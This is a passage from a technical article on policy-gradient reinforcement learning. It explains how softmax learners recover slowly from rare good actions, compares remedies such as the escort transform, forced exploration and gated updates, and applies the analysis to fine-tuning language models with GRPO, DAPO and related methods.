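where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The π(A) in the step size cancels the division by π(A) in the update, so the expected change to a logit is again proportional to its action's probability. With R and Δ both equal to 1, the log-odds rise at a rate of p(1 − p)/8, and recovery from a gap of 10 takes about 176,000 updates. The formula also requires the mean reward of the drawn action, which a learner would have to estimate.

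### Forced exploration

*Beyond variance reduction* identifies on-policy sampling as the root cause and proposes drawing actions from a separate policy that keeps every action reasonably likely. With importance weights, natural policy gradient converges in probability to the best policy for any bounded baseline. The smallest sampling probability can shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t.

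Suppose the learner chooses uniformly at random in 10 percent of rounds and from its own policy otherwise. With two actions, it draws the better one at least 5 percent of the time. At a step size of 0.1 and a baseline of zero, each such draw raises the log-odds by 0.1/0.05 = 2, so closing a gap of 10 takes five draws, or about 100 rounds. Even after it recovers, the learner keeps choosing the worse action in 5 percent of rounds.

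With the same exploration, the plain gradient's expected recovery still takes about 110,000 updates at that step size, because the importance weight restores the factor π(a). Recovering quickly from samples requires both a way to observe the neglected action and an update that is not scaled down by π(a).

### The escort transform

Mei and colleagues, in their paper on the gravitational pull of softmax, keep the ordinary gradient and replace the softmax with the escort transform:

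π(a) = |θ(a)|^m / Σ_b |θ(b)|^m

The exponent m is at least 1. The gradient for θ(a) is then proportional to

π(a)^(1−1/m) × (r(a) − r̄)

A large m behaves like the softmax, while m = 1 removes the factor. For m = 2, the factor is the square root of π(a), which still shrinks as the action becomes rare. But θ(a) is also proportional to the square root of π(a), so a given change in θ(a) has a larger relative effect when the action is rare. The two effects cancel exactly with the step size that Mei and colleagues use, which is proportional to the squared length of θ.

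For general m, that step size gives

dx/dt = Δ[p^(1−2/m)(1 − p) + p(1 − p)^(1−2/m)]

This rate equals Δ for m = 2, so with small steps the policy follows the same path as under the natural policy gradient. For m = 4, the rate is close to Δ√p when p is small, and recovery from a gap of 10 takes about 290/Δ. Mei and colleagues prove that the escort method is not mirror descent under any regularizer, but they observed that mirror descent performed much like the escort method with m = 2 in their three-action test.

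Their guarantee for the shortfall after t discrete updates is

9K^(1/m)/(c^(2−2/m) t)

where K is the number of actions and c is the best action's lowest probability during training. A smaller m weakens the dependence on c but increases the dependence on K. The transform is also not differentiable at zero when m = 1, and those runs behaved less smoothly.

The escort transform did better than softmax in the experiments. On random bandits with 10, 50 and 100 actions, the escort transform with m = 2 converged quickly at all three sizes, while the softmax learner was much slower. In a four-room maze with one goal worth 1.0 and four worth 0.7, the softmax learner often stalled at a lesser goal even with exact gradients. In an image-classification task that rewarded correct answers, the softmax learner hit plateaus even from a nearly uniform start, but the escort transform with m = 4 did not.

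Sampling adds a risk that is absent from the exact analysis. If an escort learner keeps drawing one action with a reward above the baseline, the other actions' parameters shrink at a rate proportional to |θ|^(m−1). Their probabilities then fall like t^(−m/(m−2)) for m above 2, and exponentially for m = 2. The committal rate is therefore above 1 for every finite m ≥ 2, which violates the condition of Mei and colleagues' theorem. It approaches the safe value of 1 only as m grows and the method becomes more like softmax. The image experiment shows that escort learners can still do well in practice.

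### Updating toward the best-looking action

The natural gradient and the escort transform with m = 2 shorten recovery from a given gap, but they also let the gap grow faster. Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that the escort gradient, like the softmax gradient, needs at least n updates to undo n mistaken ones. Their own proposal is the cross-entropy update, which raises log π(a) for whichever action has the highest estimated value:

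change in θ(a) = η(1{a is the best-looking action} − π(a))

The update shrinks as the favoured action approaches certainty, but not when the action that looks best is rare. With two actions and step size η, n mistaken updates produce a logit gap of only about log(2ηn), which the learner then closes at a steady pace. Recovery provably takes at most 2 + log(1 + 2ηn)/η updates. After 1,000 mistaken updates at a step size of 1, that is at most 9 updates, while the plain gradient needs at least 1,000.

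The method ignores the size of the advantage. With more than two actions, it can lower the average reward because it takes the most from the most probable alternatives, even if these are better than the rare ones. A modified version lowers all the alternatives equally and never reduces the average reward under exact updates.

Both versions need an estimated value for every action, and Laroche and Tachet des Combes classify them as incompatible with sampled updates. In the dispatch example, the program's estimate for route C would stay at −1 after the repair until the program tried C again.

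### The alternate estimator

Garg and colleagues keep the softmax and the exact gradient but change how the learner estimates that gradient from a sample. After drawing action A, their alternate estimator changes only that action's logit, by η(R − b). The standard update multiplies this change by 1 − π(A) and also adjusts the other logits. If b equals the policy's average reward, the two updates are equal on average.

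The standard and alternate learners differ most near a corner, where 1 − π(A) is almost zero. The standard learner barely reacts to noise in the leader's reward, while the alternate learner's leading logit moves by the full amount and performs a random walk. With noise of standard deviation 1, a step size of 1 and a lead of 10, half of these walks erase the lead within about 220 rounds, ignoring draws of other actions. About 8 percent have not erased it after 10,000 rounds. At a step size of 0.1, the median time rises to about 22,000 rounds.

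The alternate estimator learned to choose the best action within 1,000 rounds in the earlier three-action experiment, where the standard update and the exact gradient had both failed. When Garg and colleagues removed the reward noise, the alternate estimator failed too.

A baseline that is too high moves the policy away from a corner more directly. Each time the leading action is drawn, its logit falls by η(b − r), so with a step size of 1, a baseline 1 above the reward removes a logit lead of 10 in 10 rounds. The high baseline also biases the update. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline fixed at 4, the average update pulls the policy toward probabilities of 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55, which are inversely proportional to each reward's distance from the baseline. A baseline of −4 instead pushes the policy toward a corner, and in the experiments it made the alternate estimator perform worse than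 the standard one even from a uniform start.

A learned baseline provides only a limited amount of this push. If it moves a fraction β of the way to each new reward, an initial error of e lowers the leader's logit by about ηe/β in total before the error disappears. With η = 0.1 and e = 1, removing a lead of 10 requires β of at most 0.01. This agrees with results on a five-state chain, where an optimistic baseline worked best when the learner updated it slowly.

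In the MountainCar test with swapped controls, the learner expected a return of about −200 before the swap. The swap made its returns much worse, which left its baseline too high. The policy then became more random, and the learner recovered. An entropy bonus did not appear to help the standard estimator in the same test. The escort transform did slightly better than the alternate estimator on MountainCar and worse on Acrobot, where the learner swings up a two-link arm.

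The method relies on reward noise or a fall in the leader's reward, and neither is always present. In the dispatch example, the repair improves route C, but the rewards for A and B stay at exactly 0. With a baseline of zero, the alternate estimator makes no change until the program draws C.

### The Delightful Policy Gradient

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, multiplies each sampled update by a gate between 0 and 1:

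gate = σ((R − b) × (−log π(A)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and −log π(A) is the surprisal, which is large for a rare action. (A temperature can divide the product, but Osband keeps it at 1.) An action with probability 1 in 22,027 has a surprisal of 10. If its reward is 1 above the baseline, the gate is 0.99995 and the learner keeps nearly the whole update, whereas a reward 1 below the baseline gives a gate of 0.00005 and almost eliminates the penalty. For an action the policy nearly always takes, the gate is about one half.

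The reasoning is that a rare failure teaches the learner little, because it already avoids the action, while a rare success reveals an action it should take more often. Osband first tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by rewarding a network for correct guesses without revealing the right label. The method closed about half the gap between the ordinary policy gradient and full supervised training. It outperformed the ordinary gradient even when the latter was averaged over many guesses per image, so lower noise cannot fully explain the improvement.

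Part of the gain comes from shifting weight to images that the network gets wrong. With a baseline of zero, the ordinary gradient weights an image by p, the probability of the correct answer. The gate changes this weight to p/(1 + p). An image with p = 0.99 counts 99 times as much as one with p = 0.01 under the ordinary gradient and about 50 times as much with the gate. The gate can never change the relative weight of two images by more than a factor of two, and a rare correct answer still has a weight close to its probability.

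### Testing the claim of logarithmic escape

Mei and Osband analyse the limit in which the gate is perfectly sharp and drops every action with a negative advantage. Their escape bound, given earlier, is not purely logarithmic, and in the two-action test it comes to about 1.8 million units of time. The bound also covers only the time until either the best action catches up with the leading action or the policy leaves a region near the corner.

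The exact two-action equation gives a clearer result. Dropping the leader's negative advantage changes the rate at which the log-odds rise from 2Δp(1 − p) to

2Δp(1 − p)²

The factor p remains, and the extra factor 1 − p makes recovery slightly slower, at 11,029/Δ instead of 11,023/Δ. With the softer gate and a reward gap of 0.1, the gate on the better action starts at about 0.73 and falls as the action becomes less surprising. Recovery then takes about 40 percent longer than under the plain gradient.

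With three actions, the gate can remove most of the worst action's influence on the gradient. For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities of 0.001, 0.989 and 0.01, the plain gradient lowers the best action's log-odds against the most likely action at a rate of about 0.008. The soft gate reduces this rate to 0.0001, and the sharp gate turns the fall into a rise of 0.00012, which is no faster than in a two-action bandit.

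Mei and Osband say that the region where the best action still loses probability has measure zero, but their own approximation for the sharp gate gives a thin region with positive area. For these rewards, that region contains policies in which the best action's probability is below about four times the square of the worst action's.

Their proof of global convergence uses a different update from the one in their escape theorem and code. In the proof, each logit rises by the step size times the action's positive advantage, without the factor π(a). This is a gated form of the natural policy gradient, and it would close a gap of 10 in about 11/Δ units of time. Under this update, the best action's logit always rises faster than the leader's, so convergence does not depend on the size of the bad region. But the proof does not cover the update with the factor π(a), and a sampled version of the factor-free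 update would again have to divide by the action's probability.

### The gap sweep and the wrong-label test

Mei and Osband also ran the soft gate in their earlier experiment with a shrinking reward gap Δ. Its escape time grew almost in proportion to 1/Δ, while the plain gradient's grew faster, as the drift calculation predicts. Without the pull of the worst action, the dependence on Δ is close to that of the two-action formula. The sweep kept the starting probabilities fixed, so it did not test whether the method escapes faster as the best action becomes rarer.

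The second experiment varied how deep in the wrong corner the learner started. Mei and Osband first trained an MNIST network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for 1 to 10,000 steps. They then trained it on rewards for 10,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 runs per setting. The ordinary gradient's final error rose steadily with the number of pretraining steps, while the gated method's error stayed flat.

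Mei and Osband take this as evidence that their mechanism carries over to neural networks. However, every wrong digit earns a reward of 0, so no action is worse than the wrongly favoured one. Each image therefore lacks the bad third actions that the theorem removes. The baseline is another possible explanation. It was the network's own expected success, which is high when the network is confidently wrong. The ordinary gradient's penalties for the favoured digit and for rarer wrong digits balance on average. The gate keeps about half of the penalty for the favoured digit and suppresses most of the penalties for the rarer ones, so the favoured digit loses probability.

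### Where the gate gives the wrong answer

The gate discards information that the learner may need when states share parameters. Mei and Osband construct two equally likely states in which one parameter sets the probability p of the same action. The action earns +10 in the first state and −100 in the second, and the alternative earns 0 in both. The average drift of the parameter is

- plain gradient: −45p(1 − p)
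- sharp gate: 5p(1 − p)(1 − 11p)

The plain gradient drives p to zero, which is optimal here. The sharp gate discards the large penalty because its advantage is negative, so p settles at 1/11 and the average loss is about 4.1 per round. With the soft gate, p settles at about 0.116 and the average loss is 5.2. Separate logits for each state would avoid the conflict.

Noisy rewards cause a similar bias even without shared parameters. Suppose a risky action pays +1 with probability 0.45 and −1 with probability 0.55, while a safe action always pays 0. When the risky action is rare, the gate keeps the updates from its +1 rewards and suppresses those from its −1 rewards, so its logit rises although its mean reward is −0.1. With the average reward as the baseline, the expected sampled update is zero only when the learner takes the risky action about 81 percent of the time. This problem does not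 arise in the bandit theorems because the gate there is applied to an action's true mean advantage.

In *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, Osband (2026) acknowledges that the method is deliberately biased and depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward makes the gate sharper, and changing the baseline can change the expected direction of the update.

### The gate on old or faulty data

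The gate is easier to justify when the data come from another policy. For a recorded penalty of size 1 on an action with probability π, the gate is π/(1 + π), so the penalty's effect shrinks as the action becomes rare. In the earlier example, with a penalty at every update and a step size of 0.5, the action's probability falls to about 1 in 90 after 100 updates instead of 10⁻⁴³. A recorded success on a rare action keeps nearly its full effect. Tapering produces a similar asymmetry, but it needs the action's probability under the policy that produced the data, while the gate uses only the learner's current probability.

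Osband tested this on MNIST by drawing guesses from a copy of the network that was 1,000 updates old. Without correction, the ordinary update still had 90 percent error after 10,000 steps. Exact importance weights reduced the error to about 8 percent, and the gated method reached 2 percent without them.

A second test trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to output a short sequence of tokens in reverse. Osband added a fixed random disturbance to the logits that generated the data. When the disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.3, the gated method's error fell below 1 percent, while every comparison method stayed above 30 percent, even when given the exact probabilities of the disturbed policy. These tests isolate faults that occur in distributed training but do not include a full training system.

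## Fine-tuning language models

Developers often use a policy gradient in the last stage of training a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model chooses every token with a softmax, a correct answer that it almost never writes has almost no effect on the exact gradient, just as in a bandit. However, the model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so training on some answers also changes the probabilities of others. The probability of a rare correct answer can therefore recover much faster or slower than the bandit formulas predict.

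### Answers as actions

Each prompt corresponds to a bandit, a whole answer to an action, and the grader's score to the reward. The grader may be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences, or a program that checks the final answer. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) writes the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as the product of its token probabilities:

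π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

If an answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly every long answer is improbable, so it is more useful to consider the combined probability of all answers of one type, such as all the correct ones.

Suppose the correct answers have a combined probability of 1 percent, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and the wrong answers are at least as varied. If every answer had its own logit, the gradient would multiply each wording's advantage by a probability of 0.00001. The log-odds of a correct answer would then rise about 2,000 times more slowly than in a two-action bandit whose correct action has a probability of 1 percent. Fine-tuning is practical only because a success with one wording also makes similar wordings more likely.

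### Groups with equal scores

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer the advantage

(score − group's average score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If a type of answer has a probability of 10⁻⁴, about one in 625 groups of 16 answers will include it. When all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. The dispatch program was in the same position after its repair.

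*DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and several universities, which can be used to estimate how long this wait could be. The system trains on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 512 problems in each batch and 16 answers to each problem, so each problem returns about once every 33 batches. If a problem's correct answers had a probability of 10⁻⁴ and nothing else changed, the first correct answer would take about 20,000 batches to appear on average.

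Dividing by the standard deviation does little to offset this. A single success among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.9, and each failure gets −0.26. The division about doubles the weight of that success relative to a success in a group that is half right and half wrong.

The DAPO system also uses dynamic sampling, which discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps generating until the batch is full. This was the last of five successive changes and raised the score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 percent. Some of the gain probably comes from replacing problems the model had already mastered, since their number grew during training. Dynamic sampling doesn't make a rare answer easier to find, and an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴ still takes 10,000 attempts on average.

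### The reward-variance theorem

A learner with exact gradients has a related problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for a prompt is small whenever the model's likely answers earn similar rewards, however poor those rewards are:

‖gradient‖ ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3)

L is the answer's length in tokens, γ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the logits, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. In the bandit case, the squared length of the gradient is Σ π(a)²[r(a) − r̄]², which is at most the variance σ² because π(a)² is at most π(a).

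σ is small when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, and also when it spreads its probability over thousands of equally bad answers. Razin and colleagues think near-deterministic policies are unlikely in language models, so they focus on prompts where the likely answers are varied but equally poor.

The bound can be very loose. With two actions, a reward gap of 1 and a probability of 10⁻⁴ for the better action, σ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.28, while the gradient's actual length is 0.00014. The theorem also covers PPO at the start of each round of updates. The Adam optimizer does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with more varied rewards still dominate it.

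Razin and colleagues then fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven data sets of the GRUE benchmark. In three of the data sets, many prompts had rewards that were low on average and barely varied between answers, often because the model continued the prompt's text instead of doing the task. On NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, the correlation between a prompt's initial σ and the later change in its reward was 0.48 for PPO but only 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning on reference answers. On IMDB, a data set of film reviews where few prompts had this problem, both correlations were 0.72.

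They also tried several remedies on NarrativeQA. The table gives the best result from three settings of each adjustment.

| Training | Average reward on the training data |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.10 |
| PPO with a higher learning rate | 0.05 |
| PPO with a higher temperature | 0.08 |
| PPO with an entropy bonus | 0.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.54 |

A language model has so many possible outputs that extra randomness from a higher temperature or an entropy bonus rarely leads to a good answer. A few demonstrations worked much better. With 40 percent of the usual supervised steps and 1 percent of the labelled inputs, the model went on to reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. The demonstrations must therefore have helped on many prompts they did not include, which could not happen if each prompt were a separate bandit.

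### Accurate graders that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended this result to training time. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. Training can therefore be slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if it gives the likely answers nearly equal scores.

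In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, was trained with several graders scaled to the same range. Another reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. One grader ranked all answers correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. It raised the true reward more slowly than graders with variances of 0.31 to 0.63, which ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the model's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. Accuracy matters more in long runs, where an inaccurate grader can eventually lower the true reward.

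An engineer who corrects a mistaken penalty should therefore check whether the repaired grader scores the wrongly penalized answers above the ones the model now prefers, and by how much. If the gap is small, recovery will be slow even when the model still writes both kinds of answer.

### Correct answers that the base model rarely writes

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many graded answers a policy gradient needs. They studied a simplified language model that trains only its final layer and has exactly one correct answer to each prompt. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number is about

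(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

where α is the base model's probability of writing the correct answer, ε is the target error, and γ is now the margin by which the best possible weights separate correct tokens from wrong ones. The term 1/α is 100 if the model answers correctly 1 percent of the time, and about 28,500 at the 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ of the earlier example. It grows like the 1/p in the two-action recovery time. If the base model does no better than guessing, 1/α grows exponentially with the answer's length.

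Grading each token as the model writes it removes this exponential growth. In the 200-token example, checking every token and retrying the wrong ones would take about 210 tokens, while checking only finished answers would take about 28,500 answers. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's simulation, token-by-token rewards improved the model's performance on prompts where it started with almost no chance of a correct answer, but rewards for finished answers did not.

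Their guarantee holds only if the chance of sampling the correct answer stays at or above α throughout training. On-policy training can break this condition. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) that REINFORCE can make the best answer exponentially rare, a failure they call coverage collapse. For every small target error ε, they constructed a bandit in which the base model gives the best answers a probability of at least one in six. With exact gradients and a step size of at most 1/5, that probability drops to about exp(−c/√ε), for some positive constant c, before it recovers. The average reward rises throughout this drop. The earlier three-action example shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the best action's probability falling from 0.03 to 0.004.

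By contrast, 26 samples from this base model would include a best answer 99 percent of the time. A KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy pulls the policy strongly back toward the base model only when the best answer is already exponentially rare.

To remedy this, Huang and colleagues measure the KL penalty from a recent copy of the model instead of the base model, and update that copy repeatedly. A strong penalty then keeps each stage of training short and easy, but the model can still move far from the base over many stages. This approximates mirror descent, which drops the factor π(a) when rewards are known. For models with fixed features and a trainable softmax layer, they prove that the number of samples and updates needed depends on how often the base model answers correctly. The method prevents a collapse, but a model that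 has already lost an answer can recover it only by sampling it or seeing a demonstration.

The collapse theorem concerns specially constructed bandits with a separate logit for each answer. Huang and colleagues expect the same failure in practical training, but the theorem doesn't show how often it occurs there.

### Training on wrong answers alone

On-policy penalties can work well in practice. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers to each. One version learned only from correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from wrong answers, with a reward of −1. A weighted version used both but reduced the positive reward to 0.1.

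They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
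| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the differences in its last column amount to a few problems. The MATH results are more informative. Training on wrong answers alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points without reducing pass@256, while training on correct answers alone lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points.

The success of penalties is less surprising when we write out the two objectives. Training on correct answers raises the probability p of a correct answer, and training on wrong answers lowers 1 − p, which is the same thing. With rewards of +1 and −1, the two methods are equivalent to using baselines of −1 and +1 respectively, and the weighted version to using a baseline of about 0.82, apart from the step size. The baseline cancels in the expected on-policy update, so the differences must come from sampling noise, the reuse of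 each batch for several updates and other implementation details. The differences go in the same direction as in the earlier bandit experiments, where a low baseline made the learner commit to whatever it had already tried.

Zhu and colleagues give two further reasons why the penalties did little damage. The factor 1 − π keeps the penalty small for tokens the model is almost certain of, such as ordinary grammar, even when they appear in a wrong answer. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, though not in the weighted version.

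*Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks that were harder for the model. Both kinds of training worked where the model was already strong, but training on correct answers was consistently better on logical reasoning tasks where the model was weak. Sampling noise could explain this. If 1 answer in 100 is correct and the wrong answers vary widely, the 99 penalties push the parameters in many directions. These pushes must nearly cancel to leave the same average update as the single reward.

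*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns much more from wrong answers that are nearly right than from random errors, and it trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Entropy collapse

In many training runs, the average entropy of the model's token choices quickly falls toward zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues measured this entropy collapse in eleven open models, trained without a KL penalty, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). During the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy fell by 73 percent and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gains. The relation between the score R and the entropy H closely followed

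R = b − ae^H

where a and b are fitted constants. If the relation holds to the end, the score cannot exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy.

The entropy gradient derived earlier explains which updates cause the fall. Multiplying it by a small change Δθ(v) in each token's logit and adding over all tokens v gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(v)[log π(v) + H]Δθ(v) = −Cov(log π(v), Δθ(v))

The last step holds because the average of log π(v) is −H. Entropy therefore falls when the update raises the logits of likely tokens or lowers those of unlikely ones. The table shows single updates with a step size of 1 for a choice between three tokens.

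| Update | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Reward A | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Penalize A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Penalize C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Penalizing the most likely token raises entropy, while penalizing a rare one lowers it. On-policy training samples likely tokens most often, which helps explain why Zhu and colleagues' model kept nearly all of its entropy when trained only on wrong answers.

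*UloRL* (2025) tested this account by leaving out tokens in correct answers that the model already predicted with high confidence. Entropy rose in all three models, whereas it fell in ordinary training. Cui and colleagues instead restrict updates to the tokens with the largest covariance, with two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The training library verl, which includes the code, reports on its *Recipe* page average gains over GRPO of 2.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Sampling at a higher temperature is simpler but only postpones the entropy collapse, according to research summarized in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). *SCOPE-RL* (2025) proposes a more selective version, which uses correct answers sampled at high temperature to counteract the fall in entropy.

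Low entropy can also weaken later training, because nearly identical answers to a prompt are more likely to get equal scores and produce no gradient. But preserving entropy does not guarantee better results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, November 2026) compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the methods ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the models trained with it still solved 61 and 71 percent of the problems in a MATH test set. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

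Yu and colleagues point out that total entropy combines useful and useless variety. It falls both when a model stops making errors and when it stops using some of its correct methods. In their experiments, token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, so a model can keep its entropy high by continuing to fail in many ways.

### Asymmetric clipping

PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the batch. They stop rewarding a token once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and stop penalizing it once the ratio drops below 1 − ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only about 0.012 per batch, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. The DAPO system therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28. Its developers left the lower limit at 0.8 because they expected a looser one to let penalties push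 some tokens' probabilities to zero.

Equal percentage limits on how far a token's probability can rise or fall in one batch slightly favour penalties. With limits of 20%, a token that falls to its lower limit in one batch and rises to its upper limit in the next ends at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of its original probability. With DAPO's limits, which allow a 20% fall and a 28% rise, it ends at 0.8 × 1.28 = 1.024 times its original probability.

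In the DAPO experiments, raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and improved the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38 percent. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms the upper limit's effect on entropy and finds that suitable limits can prevent entropy collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In the Qwen3-8B experiments in *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), the higher limit prevented the collapse, but performance still stalled later. Too much entropy can also weaken the learning signal, according to the paper.

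Infrequent sampling slows the learning of a very rare answer more than clipping does. If a token appeared in a rewarded answer in every batch, its probability could rise from 10⁻⁴ to 0.5 in about 47 batches with the usual clipping limit and about 35 with DAPO's. But at a probability of 10⁻⁴, the token appears in only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers, so waiting for the first few examples takes far longer than the clipped updates.

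### Whether training narrows what a model can produce

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches models new abilities or mainly concentrates probability on solutions they could already find. According to Yu and colleagues, a study by Yue and colleagues (2025) found that it mostly concentrates probability, and showed that it can reduce the number of problems a model solves when it has many attempts. Zhu and colleagues' results on MATH fit this finding, since GRPO raised pass@1 by 13.1 points but lowered pass@256 by 1.4 points. As further support, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model matched or outperformed reinforcement learning.

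Other research has concluded that rewards for final answers can extend a model's abilities. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that prolonged training can unlock more diverse reasoning. It uses DAPO's higher clipping limit and dynamic sampling, and finds that the higher limit helps preserve entropy and reduces premature concentration on a few kinds of answer. Zhu and colleagues' weighted method improved pass@1 on MATH by 13.4 points and lost only 0.2 points at pass@256, so a large loss of breadth is not inevitable.

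Pass@k can fall sharply even when the model can still produce every answer it could before. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, pass@1 on that problem drops by only 0.9 percentage points, but pass@256 drops from 92 to 23 percent. A lower pass@256 is therefore evidence that some correct answers have become rare, which makes later recovery slow, but not that the model can no longer produce them.

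Pass@k also counts any correct answer, whatever the method. Yu and colleagues grouped correct answers by solution strategy. Every trained model they could assess used a narrower range of strategies than its starting version. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, although the researchers describe this link as exploratory.

### What shared parameters and demonstrations change

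Shared parameters can spread rewards as well as penalties. For a small update on a sampled answer y, the change in the log-probability of any other answer y′ is approximately

η(R − b) × ⟨∇log π(y), ∇log π(y′)⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the model's parameters. If the gradients point in similar directions, a reward for y also raises y′, even if the model has never written y′. The same applies to answers to different prompts.

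A simple extension of the two-action equation adds a constant c to the rate at which a suppressed answer's log-odds rise, to represent the effect of training on other prompts through shared parameters. With a starting log-odds gap of 10 and a reward gap of 1, recovery takes about 11,000 units of time if c = 0 and about 475 if c = 0.01. Shared parameters can also lower the answer's log-odds. The answer's own gradient initially raises them at a rate of only 0.00009, so a c of −0.0001 is enough to make the answer even rarer.

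An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that helpful transfer can be strong. They trained Qwen3-4B only in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without first reasoning at length. GRPO and training on wrong answers alone each raised its pass@1 on MATH in this mode to about 94 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reaches in thinking mode. The necessary ability was already in the parameters, and training made it available in non-thinking mode. Training on correct answers alone did not make this ability available.

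Training on demonstrations avoids the wait. With two actions, it works like the earlier cross-entropy update, which closed a gap of 10 in about 5.5 units of time. This is consistent with the NarrativeQA result, where a few demonstrations greatly improved PPO. But someone must know that the answer is missing and be able to write or find an example.

Other remedies from bandit theory are harder to transfer. Razin and colleagues (2025) note that the natural policy gradient would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. They also argue that near-deterministic policies are rare in language models, which limits the relevance of the corner analysis. That argument is reasonable for a model at the start of fine-tuning, but long training on reasoning tasks can produce much more concentrated policies, as the later measurements of entropy collapse show.

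### Evidence from corrected rewards

There is little direct evidence on how language models recover after a mistaken penalty is corrected. A direct test would train a model with a grader that wrongly penalizes good answers, correct the grader partway through training, and measure how long the model takes to resume giving those answers. None of the experiments described so far does this, although three come close in different ways.

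Razin and colleagues (2023) used small classification tasks with digits, photographs and pairs of sentences, which let them compute exact gradients. They first trained networks to give several labels to each input, then rewarded only one label. For some inputs, the rewarded label was not one the network had been trained to give, so the network almost never chose it. The policy gradient could not reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the policy gradient takes time at least proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the reward's initial standard deviation, compared with log(1/σ) for supervised training. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a small probability p of choosing the right label, 1/σ² is about 1/(4p), so the delay depends on p as it does in the two-action bandit. However, the right label was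 rare because of supervised training rather than a penalty, and each output was a single label instead of a long answer.

The DAPO researchers found that their training system by default penalized any answer that exceeded the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring these answers instead raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36 percent. Because the researchers compared separate training runs, the result shows how much the mistaken penalty lowered the score, but not how long a model would take to recover from it.

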